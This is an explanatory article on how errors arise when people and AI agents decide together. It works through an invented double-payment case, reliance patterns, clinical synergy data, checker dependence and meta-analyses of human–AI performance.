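# Human–AI joint decision risk: how errors arise when people and AI agents decide together

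## What is a joint decision, and when does its error belong to the pair?

A joint decision is a decision whose outcome depends on both a person's judgement and an AI system's output or action. A radiologist makes one when reading a scan with a program's suggested finding beside it, and an office worker makes one when telling software to send a payment. Such decisions can go wrong even when the person and the AI would each have decided well alone, because each changes what the other does. The person may check less, or may leave out a fact that seemed too obvious to mention, so that the system works without it. Researchers have studied errors of this sort since at least the early 1980s, first in process plants and cockpits. These errors have become a more pressing concern with AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out steps, such as sending a payment or running a command,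 as well as producing text.

### The month-end invoices

An invented case shows how such an error arises. On the last working day of the month, an overworked accounts employee has to close the payroll, file a tax return and pay forty supplier invoices before the bank's cut-off. The company provides an AI agent ("the assistant") that can read the ledger and send money from the company's account. The employee types one line telling it to pay all open supplier invoices, then turns to the payroll.

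Two of the forty invoices come from the same packaging supplier. Three weeks earlier, the supplier had phoned to say that its invoice included a delivery it had never sent, and that a corrected invoice would replace it. The employee took the call and meant to cancel the old invoice in the ledger, but never did. The corrected invoice arrived with a new number and a smaller amount, so the ledger now lists both as open. The assistant compares the supplier, amount and account number on each invoice with the ledger, finds that all forty match, and pays them. A message appears confirming that forty invoices have been settled, and the employee closes it without opening the list. The company has now paid the supplier for both the old invoice and the corrected one.

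The employee knew about the telephone call, and nothing the assistant could read recorded it. The employee also took for granted that the assistant compared invoices with delivery records, as a careful colleague would before releasing money, when in fact it had compared them only with the ledger. Had the employee made the payments by hand, the supplier's name would have brought the call to mind. Had the ledger contained the cancellation, the assistant would have paid thirty-nine invoices and left the fortieth alone. (Whether opening the list was worth the minutes it would have cost on that particular afternoon is a separate matter.)

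### Who decides what

The same forty invoices could have gone through in other ways, and the division of decisions would have been different in each.

When the AI advises, it recommends an action, and the person decides and acts. The assistant would list the invoices it considers due, and the employee would enter each payment at the bank. When the AI asks for approval, it prepares an action and stops at an approval prompt, a request for the person's permission. The employee would see "pay the packaging supplier?" and allow or refuse it. Under delegation, the person hands over the task and the agent acts without the person deciding each step. The employee in the story still decided to hand the task over, how to word it, what access to allow, and whether to check afterwards. Only the assistant made a decision about the packaging invoice itself.

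Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, make finer distinctions among five user roles. An *operator* directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A *collaborator* shares planning and execution with the agent and can take over at any time. A *consultant* gives feedback while the agent plans and carries out the work. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve, or needs a password or sign-off on something consequential. An *observer* can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. Advice corresponds to the operator's role and approval to the approver's. Delegation covers a range of arrangements, with the observer's role at the far end. Feng and colleagues also argue that the user's role is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A designer can make a very capable agent stop before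 every payment or let a mediocre one run unattended.

The formal division of decisions can overstate the person's role, though. Under approval, the person decides only on actions that trigger a prompt, and somebody has to settle beforehand which actions matter enough to trigger one. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent may have trouble telling which of its actions are consequential. If the company had set prompts only for payments above a certain sum, the packaging invoice might have been paid without one.

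### When the error belongs to the pair

A joint error is a wrong outcome that arises from how the person and the AI interact and that at least one of them would have avoided alone. Both conditions matter, as small changes to the story show.

Suppose a bug in the payment software sends the right amount to the wrong account, while every screen open to the employee shows the right account. The employee would have avoided this error when paying by hand, but it is still a plain AI fault, because the way the two worked together didn't cause it and checking the list would not have revealed it. Now suppose the employee had misunderstood the telephone call and cancelled the corrected invoice instead of the old one. This is a plain human slip that the assistant carried out, because the employee would have sent the same wrong amount by hand, and the assistant, reading the same ledger, would have sent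 it too.

A workable test is whether the error would disappear if both parties kept the same abilities and only the handover changed, meaning what the person tells the system, what the system displays, and who looks at what and when. If it would, the error belongs to the pair. In the invoice case, a note in the ledger or a glance at the list would have prevented the error. The test does not always separate joint errors cleanly from those of one party. A better assistant might have flagged two open invoices from one supplier, and a customer could fairly call the missing warning a defect. Calling an error joint does not clear either party of blame, but it does identify the handover as another place where somebody could have prevented the error.

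*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) sorts the cases more formally, by whether the person's own judgement, the AI's judgement and the final decision were each right. The final decision is wrong in four of the eight possible combinations. The last column of the table applies the definition of joint error to their scheme.

| Person's own judgement | AI's judgement | Final decision | Name in Campagner and colleagues | Is it a joint error? |
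|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | wrong | detrimental over-reliance | Yes: the person alone would have avoided it |
| wrong | right | wrong | detrimental self-reliance | Yes, if the person saw the AI's answer and rejected it; a plain slip if the person never consulted it |
| right | right | wrong | detrimental under-reliance | Yes: either alone would have avoided it |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | detrimental reliance | No: two separate errors coincide |

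The double payment belongs in the top row, but the scheme assumes that the person forms a judgement, and under delegation the employee never formed one about this invoice. "Right" in the first column therefore has to mean that the employee would have decided correctly if they had reviewed the invoice themselves. An experimenter can estimate this with a control group who do the task unaided, but an auditor reviewing a single payment usually has to guess.

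*Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) reviews work from healthcare, journalism, defence and other fields and concludes that many failures of collaboration come from human and technical causes acting on each other, rather than from isolated technical defects. Such failures can start with "authority confusion", where unclear design blurs who is responsible for what, as happened with the delivery records. Because the paper synthesises existing studies, it is better evidence that the pattern recurs across fields than of how often it occurs.

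### Worse than whom?

The claim that people and AI "do worse together" can mean three things, and much of the disagreement about the evidence comes from mixing them up. Here, *h* is the accuracy of the person alone, *a* is the accuracy of the AI alone, and *p* is the accuracy of the pair.

- The pair is worse than the person alone when *p* < *h*. The AI's help did harm.
- The pair is worse than the better of the two when *p* < max(*h*, *a*). Somebody would have done better by leaving the decision to one party.
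- The pair is worse than both when *p* < min(*h*, *a*). Even the weaker party would have done better alone.

In *AutoAnalysis*, an automatically updated pooling of experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) call it augmentation when the pair beats the person alone, and synergy when it beats the better of the person and the AI. Campagner and colleagues say synergy requires the pair to beat both the AI (*p* > *a*) and the person (*p* > *h*), and the second condition is augmentation. Some invented accuracies show how the comparisons can give different results.

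| Person alone | AI alone | Pair | Worse than the person? | Worse than the better one? | Worse than both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 85% | no | yes | no |
| 90% | 80% | 85% | yes | yes | no |
| 80% | 90% | 75% | yes | yes | yes |
| 80% | 90% | 93% | no | no | no |

A pair that is worse than both the person and the AI is also worse than the person, and a pair that is worse than the person is also worse than the better of the two, but neither implication holds in reverse. The top row leads to arguments because a vendor can truthfully report that the AI raised accuracy by five points, and a critic can truthfully reply that the person's involvement lowered it by five compared with the AI alone. This case is common. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, a study of automated aids in a dynamic decision task, reports that a human–automation team typically performs somewhere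 between the person alone and the automation alone.

Many experiments cannot show whether a pair achieved synergy, because they never measured the AI's performance alone. Of the 1,955 effect sizes that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, only 171 came with that measurement. The rest can show only whether people did better with the AI's help than without it.

The right baseline for judging a pair depends on which alternatives are available. If a hospital will not let software diagnose alone, the practical baseline is the unaided doctor, and a pair that is right 85% of the time improves on a doctor who is right 80% of the time. If the software could run alone and would score higher than the pair, the same 85% looks like a loss. For the accounts department, the baseline is an exhausted employee entering forty payments by hand, who might well have mistyped one of them.

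All three comparisons concern averages over many decisions, whereas a joint error is a single wrong outcome. A pair can achieve synergy overall and still make joint errors, as long as it corrects more errors than it creates. Even two accurate parties can create more errors than they correct, depending on the probabilities involved. The double payment is a joint error whatever the assistant's record over the year, but by itself it is poor evidence that the employee should have stopped using the assistant.

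### The idea before AI agents

The argument that automation can create human error while removing it goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about process plants, with examples from flight decks. Bainbridge observed that designers regard the operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the tasks designers could not automate, which tend to be the hard ones. Skills also fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months watching a machine may be an inexperienced one by the time it fails. Failures are likely to involve unusual conditions, when the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

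The company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, then ironically asks the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. If the computer's decisions use more information than a person can take in, the operator cannot verify them in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Making the operator keep a log does not solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Her paper is a short argument based on other people's studies, with no new experiment, and it concerns operators of chemical processes. Even so, one point she drew from earlier work closely fits the accounts office. She noted that a person must know which tasks the computer is handling and how, or the same problems arise as in a human team that has not settled who is responsible for what.

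In the same years, engineers and psychologists began to treat the person and the machine as one system. Hollnagel and Woods (1999), in *Cognitive systems engineering*, a reprint of a 1983 paper, start from the fact that the operator has a mental model of the machine and the machine has a built-in image of the operator. The designer's job is to make that image fit the machine's actual users, in how they think as well as in what they can physically do. In the invoice case, the model and the image were both wrong, because the employee believed that the assistant checked invoices against delivery records, and the assistant was designed for a user whose ledger was up to date.

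Two years after that paper appeared, Woods explained in *Cognitive Technologies* what this meant for expert systems, the AI advisers of the day. Designers judged such a program by whether its solutions were usually right, and left the user to collect data for it and filter out its bad answers. The user remained responsible for the outcome, but in practice could only accept or reject what the machine offered. Woods thought this pushed people towards rejecting everything or leaving the decision to the machine, and warned that the joint system might then do no better than the machine alone, or even worse. In the terms above, that is a failure of synergy, which he attributed to the way the two were set up to work together.

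### Names for the ways people misjudge a machine

Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) uses under-reliance more broadly, for any failure to use an AI to its full potential, and in the older literature on automation Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance "misuse". Over-reliance and under-reliance both describe what somebody did in a given case, so an experimenter who knows the right answers can count the instances. Neither implies foolishness, because a person who always follows a system that is right 99 times in 100 will also follow it when it is wrong, and may still have chosen the best available policy.

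Automation bias and complacency help to explain over-reliance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes automation bias as relying too heavily on automated output while discounting contradictory information. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, what people overlook includes their own correct judgement. Complacency is monitoring a usually reliable system less closely than its remaining errors warrant. If the employee had opened the list, seen the packaging supplier twice, remembered the call and still let both payments stand because the assistant had presumably checked, that would have been automation bias. Closing the message unread is nearer to complacency.

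Automation bias and complacency overlap. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes a widely used definition of automation bias from Mosier and colleagues. The definition covers errors of commission, where people wrongly follow a machine's directive, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem because the machine failed to flag it. Omission errors so defined look much like complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. It found each of them in experts as well as novices, and found that simple practice does not cure complacency. Its evidence, like most of the classic work on the subject, predates today's AI agents.

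*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* lists the conditions under which clinicians using imperfect decision-support software are least likely to catch an error: the system has generally been reliable, several tasks compete for their attention, and their shift is nearly over. Applying this list to supplier payments is an inference, but the employee with a payroll to close on the last afternoon of the month meets at least the condition about competing tasks.

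## How can two accurate parties decide worse together?

Two accurate parties decide worse together when they lead each other into more errors than they catch for each other. A few counts are enough to tell whether this has happened.

### The pair's error rate

Take a decision with two possible answers, in which the person sees the AI's output and then accepts or overrides it. The final answer can be wrong in only two ways. Either the AI was wrong and the person accepted its output, or the AI was right and the person overrode it. Adding the two gives the pair's error rate:

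P(pair wrong) = P(AI wrong) × P(person accepts, given AI wrong) + P(AI right) × P(person overrides, given AI right)

With more than two possible answers the true rate can be higher, because someone can replace a wrong output with a different wrong answer.

Suppose a person and an AI work through the same 1,000 cases, and each alone would get 50 wrong. When they decide together, the person accepts 40 of the AI's 50 wrong outputs and overrides 19 of its 950 right ones. The pair gets 59 cases wrong, an error rate of 5.9% (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.059), compared with 5% for either alone.

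This person overrides 20% of the AI's wrong outputs and only 2% of its right ones, so they are ten times as likely to step in when they should. But the AI is right nineteen times as often as it is wrong, so in 1,000 cases they override 19 right outputs and only 10 wrong ones. To improve on this AI while still overriding 2% of its right outputs, they would have to override more than 38% of its wrong ones.

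The more accurate the AI is, the more accurate a person's overrides must be to improve the joint result. If the AI erred on only 10 cases in 1,000, a person who overrode 2% of its correct outputs would add about 20 errors, twice as many as they could remove by catching every mistake. Accepting every output would then produce fewer errors, but it would also leave nobody checking the AI.

The person's own accuracy appears nowhere in the formula. It affects the result only through what the person accepts and overrides, which is why a high score on unaided work doesn't guarantee a good result with the AI. (Why people accept and override as they do is a question for psychology, and the arithmetic is the same whatever the reason.)

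### Eight patterns

To see who misled whom, one also needs to know what the person would have decided alone. Campagner and colleagues describe each case with three digits, for the person, the AI and the final decision in that order, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Pattern 100 means that the person was right but the AI and the final decision were wrong. The table lists all eight patterns and shows one possible way to divide the 1,000 cases among them, assuming that the person and the AI would both have been wrong on three cases.

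| Pattern | Person at first | AI | Final decision | Name | Cases in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | right | right | right | beneficial reliance | 903 |
| 110 | right | right | wrong | detrimental under-reliance | 0 |
| 101 | right | wrong | right | beneficial self-reliance | 10 |
| 100 | right | wrong | wrong | detrimental over-reliance | 37 |
| 011 | wrong | right | right | beneficial over-reliance | 28 |
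| 010 | wrong | right | wrong | detrimental self-reliance | 19 |
| 001 | wrong | wrong | right | beneficial under-reliance | 0 |
| 000 | wrong | wrong | wrong | detrimental reliance | 3 |

In Campagner's scheme, "over-reliance" means any switch to the AI's answer, whether that answer is right or wrong, so "beneficial over-reliance" is not a contradiction.

In the example, the AI corrected 28 of the person's errors but led them into 37 new ones, so the pair made nine more errors than the person would have made alone. The person corrected 10 of the AI's errors but replaced its right answer with a wrong one 19 times, so the pair also made nine more errors than the AI would have made alone. The two losses match because the person and the AI were equally accurate on their own.

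Pattern 110 is odd because the final decision is wrong even though both parties were right and agreed. None of the 1,000 cases show this pattern, but it does occur among real clinicians.

### When the pair beats both

Synergy depends on how the pair settles its disagreements. Campagner and colleagues state the requirement as three conditions.

- **Human correction:** when the final decision sides with the person against the AI, the AI is wrong more often than it is right. In symbols, Pr(101) > Pr(010).
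- **Algorithmic correction:** when the final decision sides with the AI against the person's first judgement, that judgement was wrong more often than right. In symbols, Pr(011) > Pr(100).
- **Agreement:** when the person and the AI give the same answer, that answer is final. In symbols, Pr(110) = Pr(001) = 0.

If agreement holds, the pair achieves synergy exactly when human correction and algorithmic correction both hold. The reason is plain subtraction. The final decision is right in patterns 001, 011, 101 and 111, and the AI is right in patterns 010, 011, 110 and 111. Taking the AI's accuracy *a* from the pair's accuracy *p* cancels the patterns that appear in both lists. Doing the same with the person's accuracy *h* gives a matching result:

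*p* − *a* = [Pr(101) − Pr(010)] − [Pr(110) − Pr(001)]

*p* − *h* = [Pr(011) − Pr(100)] − [Pr(110) − Pr(001)]

If people always keep an answer that both parties agreed on, the last bracket in each line is zero, leaving only human correction in the upper line and algorithmic correction in the lower one. If people sometimes abandon agreed answers, the pair can still achieve synergy, provided that each correction margin exceeds the net loss from abandoning them.

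In the 1,000 cases, human correction fails (10 against 19) and so does algorithmic correction (28 against 37), so the pair is less accurate than either party alone. If only one had failed, the pair's accuracy would have been between the person's and the AI's. When agreement holds and the AI is the more accurate party, human correction alone is enough for the pair to beat both, because a pair that beats the AI must also beat the less accurate person. If the person is the more accurate party instead, algorithmic correction is enough for the same reason.

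### Seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues checked these conditions against seven sets of clinical decisions. In each, clinicians gave a diagnosis unaided, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. Twelve radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans, 21 medical professionals read electrocardiograms (ECGs), and seven orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures on X-rays. A group of 274 medical professionals from across Europe took part in three endoscopy studies on bleeding, inflammatory lesions and ulcerative colitis. In the last study, 21 endoscopists diagnosed colorectal lesions from video clips. The AI was real in the X-ray and colorectal studies and simulated in the rest.

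The table leaves out patterns 111 and 000, which cancel in the subtraction.

| Study | Person alone | AI alone | Pair | 101 vs 010 | 011 vs 100 | 110 vs 001 | Synergy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 vs 238 | 46 vs 21 | 11 vs 1 | no |
| ECG | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 vs 102 | 71 vs 12 | 0 vs 1 | no |
| Spinal X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 vs 9 | 38 vs 5 | 16 vs 10 | yes |
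| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 vs 649 | 376 vs 75 | 53 vs 4 | no |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 vs 350 | 184 vs 61 | 10 vs 3 | no |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 vs 345 | 174 vs 141 | 15 vs 52 | yes |
| Endoscopy, colorectal | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 vs 251 | 827 vs 540 | 173 vs 245 | yes |

Three of the seven pairs achieved synergy. The accuracy of the other four fell between the person's and the AI's, so no pair was less accurate overall than both of its members. The result in the 1,000-case example is arithmetically possible, but it didn't occur in these studies, although many individual joint errors did. Clinicians gave up a right diagnosis for the AI's wrong one 855 times in 27,221 decisions. In another 278, about 1%, the clinician and the AI were both right at first, but the final decision was wrong. Campagner's team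 associates that pattern with extreme aversion to algorithms, though the counts can't show what the clinicians were thinking.

The X-ray study has the largest gain, nine percentage points, even though its clinicians broke the agreement condition. They changed 16 shared right answers to wrong ones and corrected 10 shared wrong answers, a net loss of six correct answers. This loss had little effect because the correction margins were 36 and 33 cases. The study is also the smallest, with 288 decisions by seven orthopaedists.

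In all four pairs without synergy, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, algorithmic correction held and human correction failed. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and argue that a strong AI can prevent synergy because people rely on it and stop noticing when it is wrong. They call these occasions "broken leg" cases, the psychologist Paul Meehl's term for the uncommon times when a person correctly sees that a formula has gone wrong. The supplier's telephone call in the invoice story would have been one.

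The pattern appears in the data, but the explanation fits the counts poorly. Clinicians in these four studies kept their right answer 85% to 91% of the time when the AI was wrong, but switched from a wrong answer only 16% to 41% of the time when the AI was right. Human correction failed chiefly because clinicians kept their wrong answers. In the knee study, for example, only the clinician was right in 223 cases, while clinicians kept a wrong answer in 238 cases where the AI was right. They would therefore have failed the condition even if they had never given in to the AI's errors, and the same is true of the ECG and bleeding studies.

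A simpler reading is that a more accurate AI produces more cases in which only the AI is right, so the same stubbornness causes more errors. The set-up may have encouraged that stubbornness, since everyone had committed to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The seven studies can't show which reading is correct because they were not designed as a controlled test of the trap.

### Errors on the same cases

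Everything so far depends on disagreements between the person and the AI, and the number of disagreements depends on error correlation, the degree to which the two are wrong on the same cases. If each errs on 5% of cases and their errors are independent, they should err together on 5% of 5%, or about 2.5 cases in 1,000, compared with the three assumed in the example.

Even if a pair settled every disagreement correctly, it would still make the errors that both parties share, as long as nobody overturned an answer on which both agreed. Shared errors therefore set a floor under the pair's error rate. With three shared errors, the pair would be wrong at least three times in 1,000. With 40, it would be wrong at least 40 times, and if all 50 were shared, neither party could correct the other. How far above the floor the pair ends up depends on what the person accepts and overrides. The pair in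 the example had a floor of three and made 59 errors.

Low error correlation therefore helps a pair only if they resolve their disagreements well. If both parties make all the same errors, they will do exactly as well together as either would alone. Parties that err on different cases have more to gain from deciding together, but they also have more disagreements that they could resolve wrongly.

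### The AI as a second pair of eyes

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) defends the use of imperfect AI because its errors can have a low correlation with people's errors. The paper responds to LabSafety Bench, which tests how well AI models recognise laboratory hazards. The benchmark's developers judged current models unsafe to deploy because they did not exceed 70% accuracy in identifying hazards. Radpour objects that safety engineers combine imperfect layers with different weaknesses rather than look for one perfect monitor. A hazard then has to get past every layer to do harm. A language model does not tire on a night shift or grow used to a risky shortcut, so it may notice what a tired researcher overlooks.

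If the person and the AI miss hazards independently, the chance that both miss a given hazard is the product of their miss rates.

| Situation | Person spots | AI spots | Both miss | Gain over the person alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary person, weak AI | 80% | 60% | 20% × 40% = 8% | 12 points |
| Ordinary person, average AI | 80% | 70% | 20% × 30% = 6% | 14 points |
| Tired person on a night shift | 50% | 70% | 50% × 30% = 15% | 35 points |

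These figures are illustrative. An AI that is less reliable than the person can still help, and it can help most when the person is performing worst. But the multiplication works only if the misses are independent and the person acts on the warning.

Out of 100 hazards, a person misses 20 and the average AI misses 30. If the misses are independent, the AI catches 14 of the person's 20, and six get through. If the hazards that are hard for the person are also hard for the AI, the AI may miss all 20 too, and then all 20 get through. If the misses are independent but the person heeds only half of the 14 useful warnings, 13 hazards get through, more than twice the six in the table. Radpour acknowledges both points, making the gain depend on the person's willingness to act on the AI's prompts and describing correlated errors, such as those of people who defer uncritically to wrong outputs, as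 the most dangerous situation.

The figures in the table also depend on the person looking just as hard as before. If the person relaxes because the AI is watching, and spots only 60% of hazards instead of 80%, 12% of hazards get past both. That is still better than the 20% the person would have missed alone. The benefit would disappear only if the person's detection rate fell to about one hazard in three, provided that the misses stay independent.

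The calculation leaves out false alarms. Radpour treats them as friction, which is reasonable in a laboratory where a needless pause wastes minutes and a missed hazard can cause an explosion. It is less reasonable in diagnosis, where accepting a false alarm can mean treating a healthy patient. The pair's error rate in diagnosis has to include both missed problems and false alarms.

### When the checker is not independent

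Nuclear engineers faced the problem of independence between human checkers decades ago. Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), sets out the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Suppose one person does a job and another checks it, and each fails one time in ten. If their failures are independent, both fail one time in a hundred. The handbook describes such independence as "most unusual".

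One of its examples shows how large the mistake can be. An operator has to reopen two neighbouring valves after maintenance, and the system will work if either is open. The chance of forgetting each valve is one in a hundred. The example assumes that an operator who forgets one will always forget the other, so the chance that both stay shut is also one in a hundred. Multiplying the two chances, as if the errors were independent, would give one in 10,000.

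THERP's remedy is to choose one of five levels of dependence and raise the chance of a second failure accordingly. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, combine the five formulas into one. If *k* is the probability that the checker would miss an error when working independently, and *d* is the degree of dependence, then

P(checker misses, given that the first party erred) = *d* + (1 − *d*) × *k*

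In one model, a checker repeats the first party's error in a share *d* of cases and judges the rest independently. The table applies the formula to a checker who would miss 10% of errors when judging independently. The last column is based on 50 AI errors for this checker to find.

| Dependence | *d* | Formula | Checker misses | Errors left out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | *k* | 10% | 5 |
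| Low | 1/20 | (1 + 19*k*) / 20 | 14.5% | about 7 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | (1 + 6*k*) / 7 | 22.9% | about 11 |
| High | 1/2 | (1 + *k*) / 2 | 55% | about 28 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 100% | 50 |

Even low dependence increases the number of missed errors by nearly half, and at high dependence a checker who is nominally 90% reliable misses more than half of all errors.

Choosing the level of dependence takes judgement. Swain and Guttmann advise that dependence rises when two tasks are close together in time or space, when they serve related functions, and when the people doing them have similar training and status. They illustrate the levels with a tax return. A firm that prepares the return from a customer's records cannot detect a believable but wrong expense, so it depends completely on the customer for that item. If the customer also works out the return separately, the two calculations are independent.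 A person who checks a column by adding it again from the top has high dependence on the first attempt. Adding from the bottom lowers the dependence, although a 3 that looks like an 8 may mislead the same person both times.

The example is easy to apply to the double payment, although THERP was written for people in control rooms, not AI agents. If the employee had checked the forty payments against the ledger, the check would have been completely dependent on the assistant's work, because the assistant had used the same ledger, which lacked the cancellation. A check by a colleague using the delivery records would have been much closer to independent.

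The percentages in the table are more precise than the knowledge behind them. Yang and Park point out that the values of *d* never had a documented technical basis and that the handbook recommended revising them. Analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. Yang and Park began estimating *d* from student operators running a simulated reactor, and got values from about 20% to 100% for eight pairs of actions, all above THERP's "moderate" level. These estimates are very rough because each rests on only one or two runs in which both actions failed. Dependence tended to be weaker when the two actions were in different areas of the screen, which agrees with the old advice about distance. The NRC has since developed a newer model of how failure of one action changes the circumstances of the next.

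### How alike are the errors of people and AI?

In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) directly measured how closely errors in human forecasts matched those of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, which are now older models. They calculated the correlation between the sizes of human and model errors, ignoring direction, on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation was 0.963 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and 0.216 on 43 social science experiments whose results people and models had tried to predict.

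Part of the ForecastBench figure probably reflects unlikely events. When one happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, and no choice of adviser would help. The lower figure for the social science experiments suggests that the overlap varies greatly between tasks.

Byun and Wilder also tried to make the models err differently, for instance by telling them to reason against the obvious view. That instruction lowered the correlation to 0.498 on ForecastBench and to −0.338 on the social science experiments, the only negative correlation among the 12 combinations of prompt and task. In that case, combining the two forecasts cautiously reduced the average squared error by about 6% compared with the best use of the human forecasts alone.

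Byun and Wilder's theory explains why it matters whether the person's errors and the AI's are positively correlated. Someone who knew exactly how the AI's answers relate to the truth could benefit from any new information in them, whatever the correlation, but people rarely know this about a new model or task. They ask when someone without that knowledge can be sure to gain by giving the AI some weight. If the AI's answers track the truth at least a little and its errors are not positively correlated with the person's, a cautious rule guarantees an improvement. If the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee holds only when the AI is informative enough, and the person uncertain enough, to outweigh the correlation. Guaranteed improvement is a stricter standard than doing better on average, so a pair that fails it may still gain.

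### Counting the same evidence twice

A person can also misjudge how correlated the AI's advice is with their own judgement. In correlation neglect, they treat the two as independent when both rest on the same evidence. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) work out how much this worsens decisions in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*.

One example shows how much independent agreement strengthens a diagnosis. A disease affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. Based on one flag alone, the chance that the patient is ill is 6.5%, because healthy patients far outnumber ill ones. If the doctor and the AI draw on independent evidence, such as a bedside examination and laboratory records, two flags raise the chance to 83.1%.

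If the AI in this example instead reads the same scan as the doctor and responds to the same features, its flag adds no information and the chance stays at 6.5%. A doctor who neglects the correlation will still feel 83% sure and may start a treatment that the evidence does not support.

Amin and colleagues turn this into a general model in which a person estimates some quantity and wants the squared error to be small. The overlap, *λ*, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. The person knows how accurate each source is and weights it accordingly, and makes only one mistake, which is to treat the sources as independent. The expected squared error of the pair is then

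1/*T* + 2*λτ*<sub>A</sub>/*T*², where *T* = *τ*<sub>0</sub> + *τ*<sub>H</sub> + *τ*<sub>A</sub>

Each *τ* measures the precision of one source of knowledge: *τ*<sub>0</sub> for what anyone knew beforehand, *τ*<sub>H</sub> for the person's evidence and *τ*<sub>A</sub> for the AI's. The term 1/*T* is the error the pair would have if the sources were independent, and the other term is the error added by their overlap.

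If all three precisions are 1 and the overlap is 90%, the person and the AI each have an expected squared error of 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 alone. Combining their estimates correctly would reduce the error slightly, to 0.487. If the person counts the shared evidence twice, the error rises to 1/3 + 1.8/9 = 0.533, which is worse than either party alone. This can happen even when the person is not lazy, tired or badly informed about the AI's accuracy.

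The harm depends on how much of the AI's evidence the person already knows. In the model, even a weak AI helps when this overlap is less than half. Above half, a weak AI makes the person worse than they would be alone, and the AI has to be considerably stronger before it helps. Making the AI stronger does not necessarily reduce the overlap, which stays about the same if the AI draws more information from the same sources. The model is deliberately simple, but its central assumption has experimental support. The paper cites several studies in which people neglected correlation, including one of radiologists using AI predictions.

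Correlation neglect could also have misled the accounts employee. Suppose the assistant's message had added that all forty invoices matched the ledger, which the employee kept. The employee could easily have taken this as a second opinion on whether the company owed the money, but the match would only have confirmed that the assistant had read the ledger correctly.

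## Do people and AI decide better together than apart?

On average, people do better with AI than without it, but worse than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found this in the October 2026 run of AutoAnalysis, the largest pooling of experiments on the subject. Results vary widely. In one experiment, nurses who saw misleading predictions could no longer tell emergencies from stable patients. In a Swedish trial, radiologists working with AI found more cancers with far less reading.

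### The size of the effect

The 1,955 comparisons in AutoAnalysis come from 420 papers, all on generative AI. Some of the experiments measured accuracy, others speed or the quality of a text. To put these on one scale, Vaccaro's team used Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within each group (the standard deviation), with a small correction for small samples. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points within each group, a *g* of 0.5 means a difference of five points between the averages.

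People with AI outperformed people without it by *g* = 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61), or a little over five points on that test. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person with AI would outscore a random person without it about 65% of the time. But the pair scored about three and a half points lower than the better of the person and the AI alone (*g* = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). This second figure comes from the 171 comparisons, in 54 experiments, that also measured the AI alone.

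The second comparison is strict because researchers identify the better party after seeing the scores, whereas a manager has to guess beforehand. When nobody knows whether the person or the software is more reliable, pairing them may be reasonable even if the pair scores a few points lower than the better one would have alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), an earlier analysis by the same three researchers, found much the same with older systems. It pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, when most of the AI under study classified or predicted things rather than generating text. Pairs beat people alone by an effect size of 0.64, but fell short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23. According to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, an essay on how people talk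 about AI, people with AI outperformed people alone in 85% of those studies. The two analyses have almost no experiments in common, so the newer one is a real replication, though by the same team with much the same method. It does not show that pairs have got worse since 2024, because the confidence intervals around −0.23 and −0.35 overlap and the tasks were different.

### Who was better to begin with

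In the 2024 analysis, the pair's performance depended heavily on whether the people or the AI were stronger. The pair beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. One research group's experiments show this contrast clearly because the task changed while the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy stayed the same.

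| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

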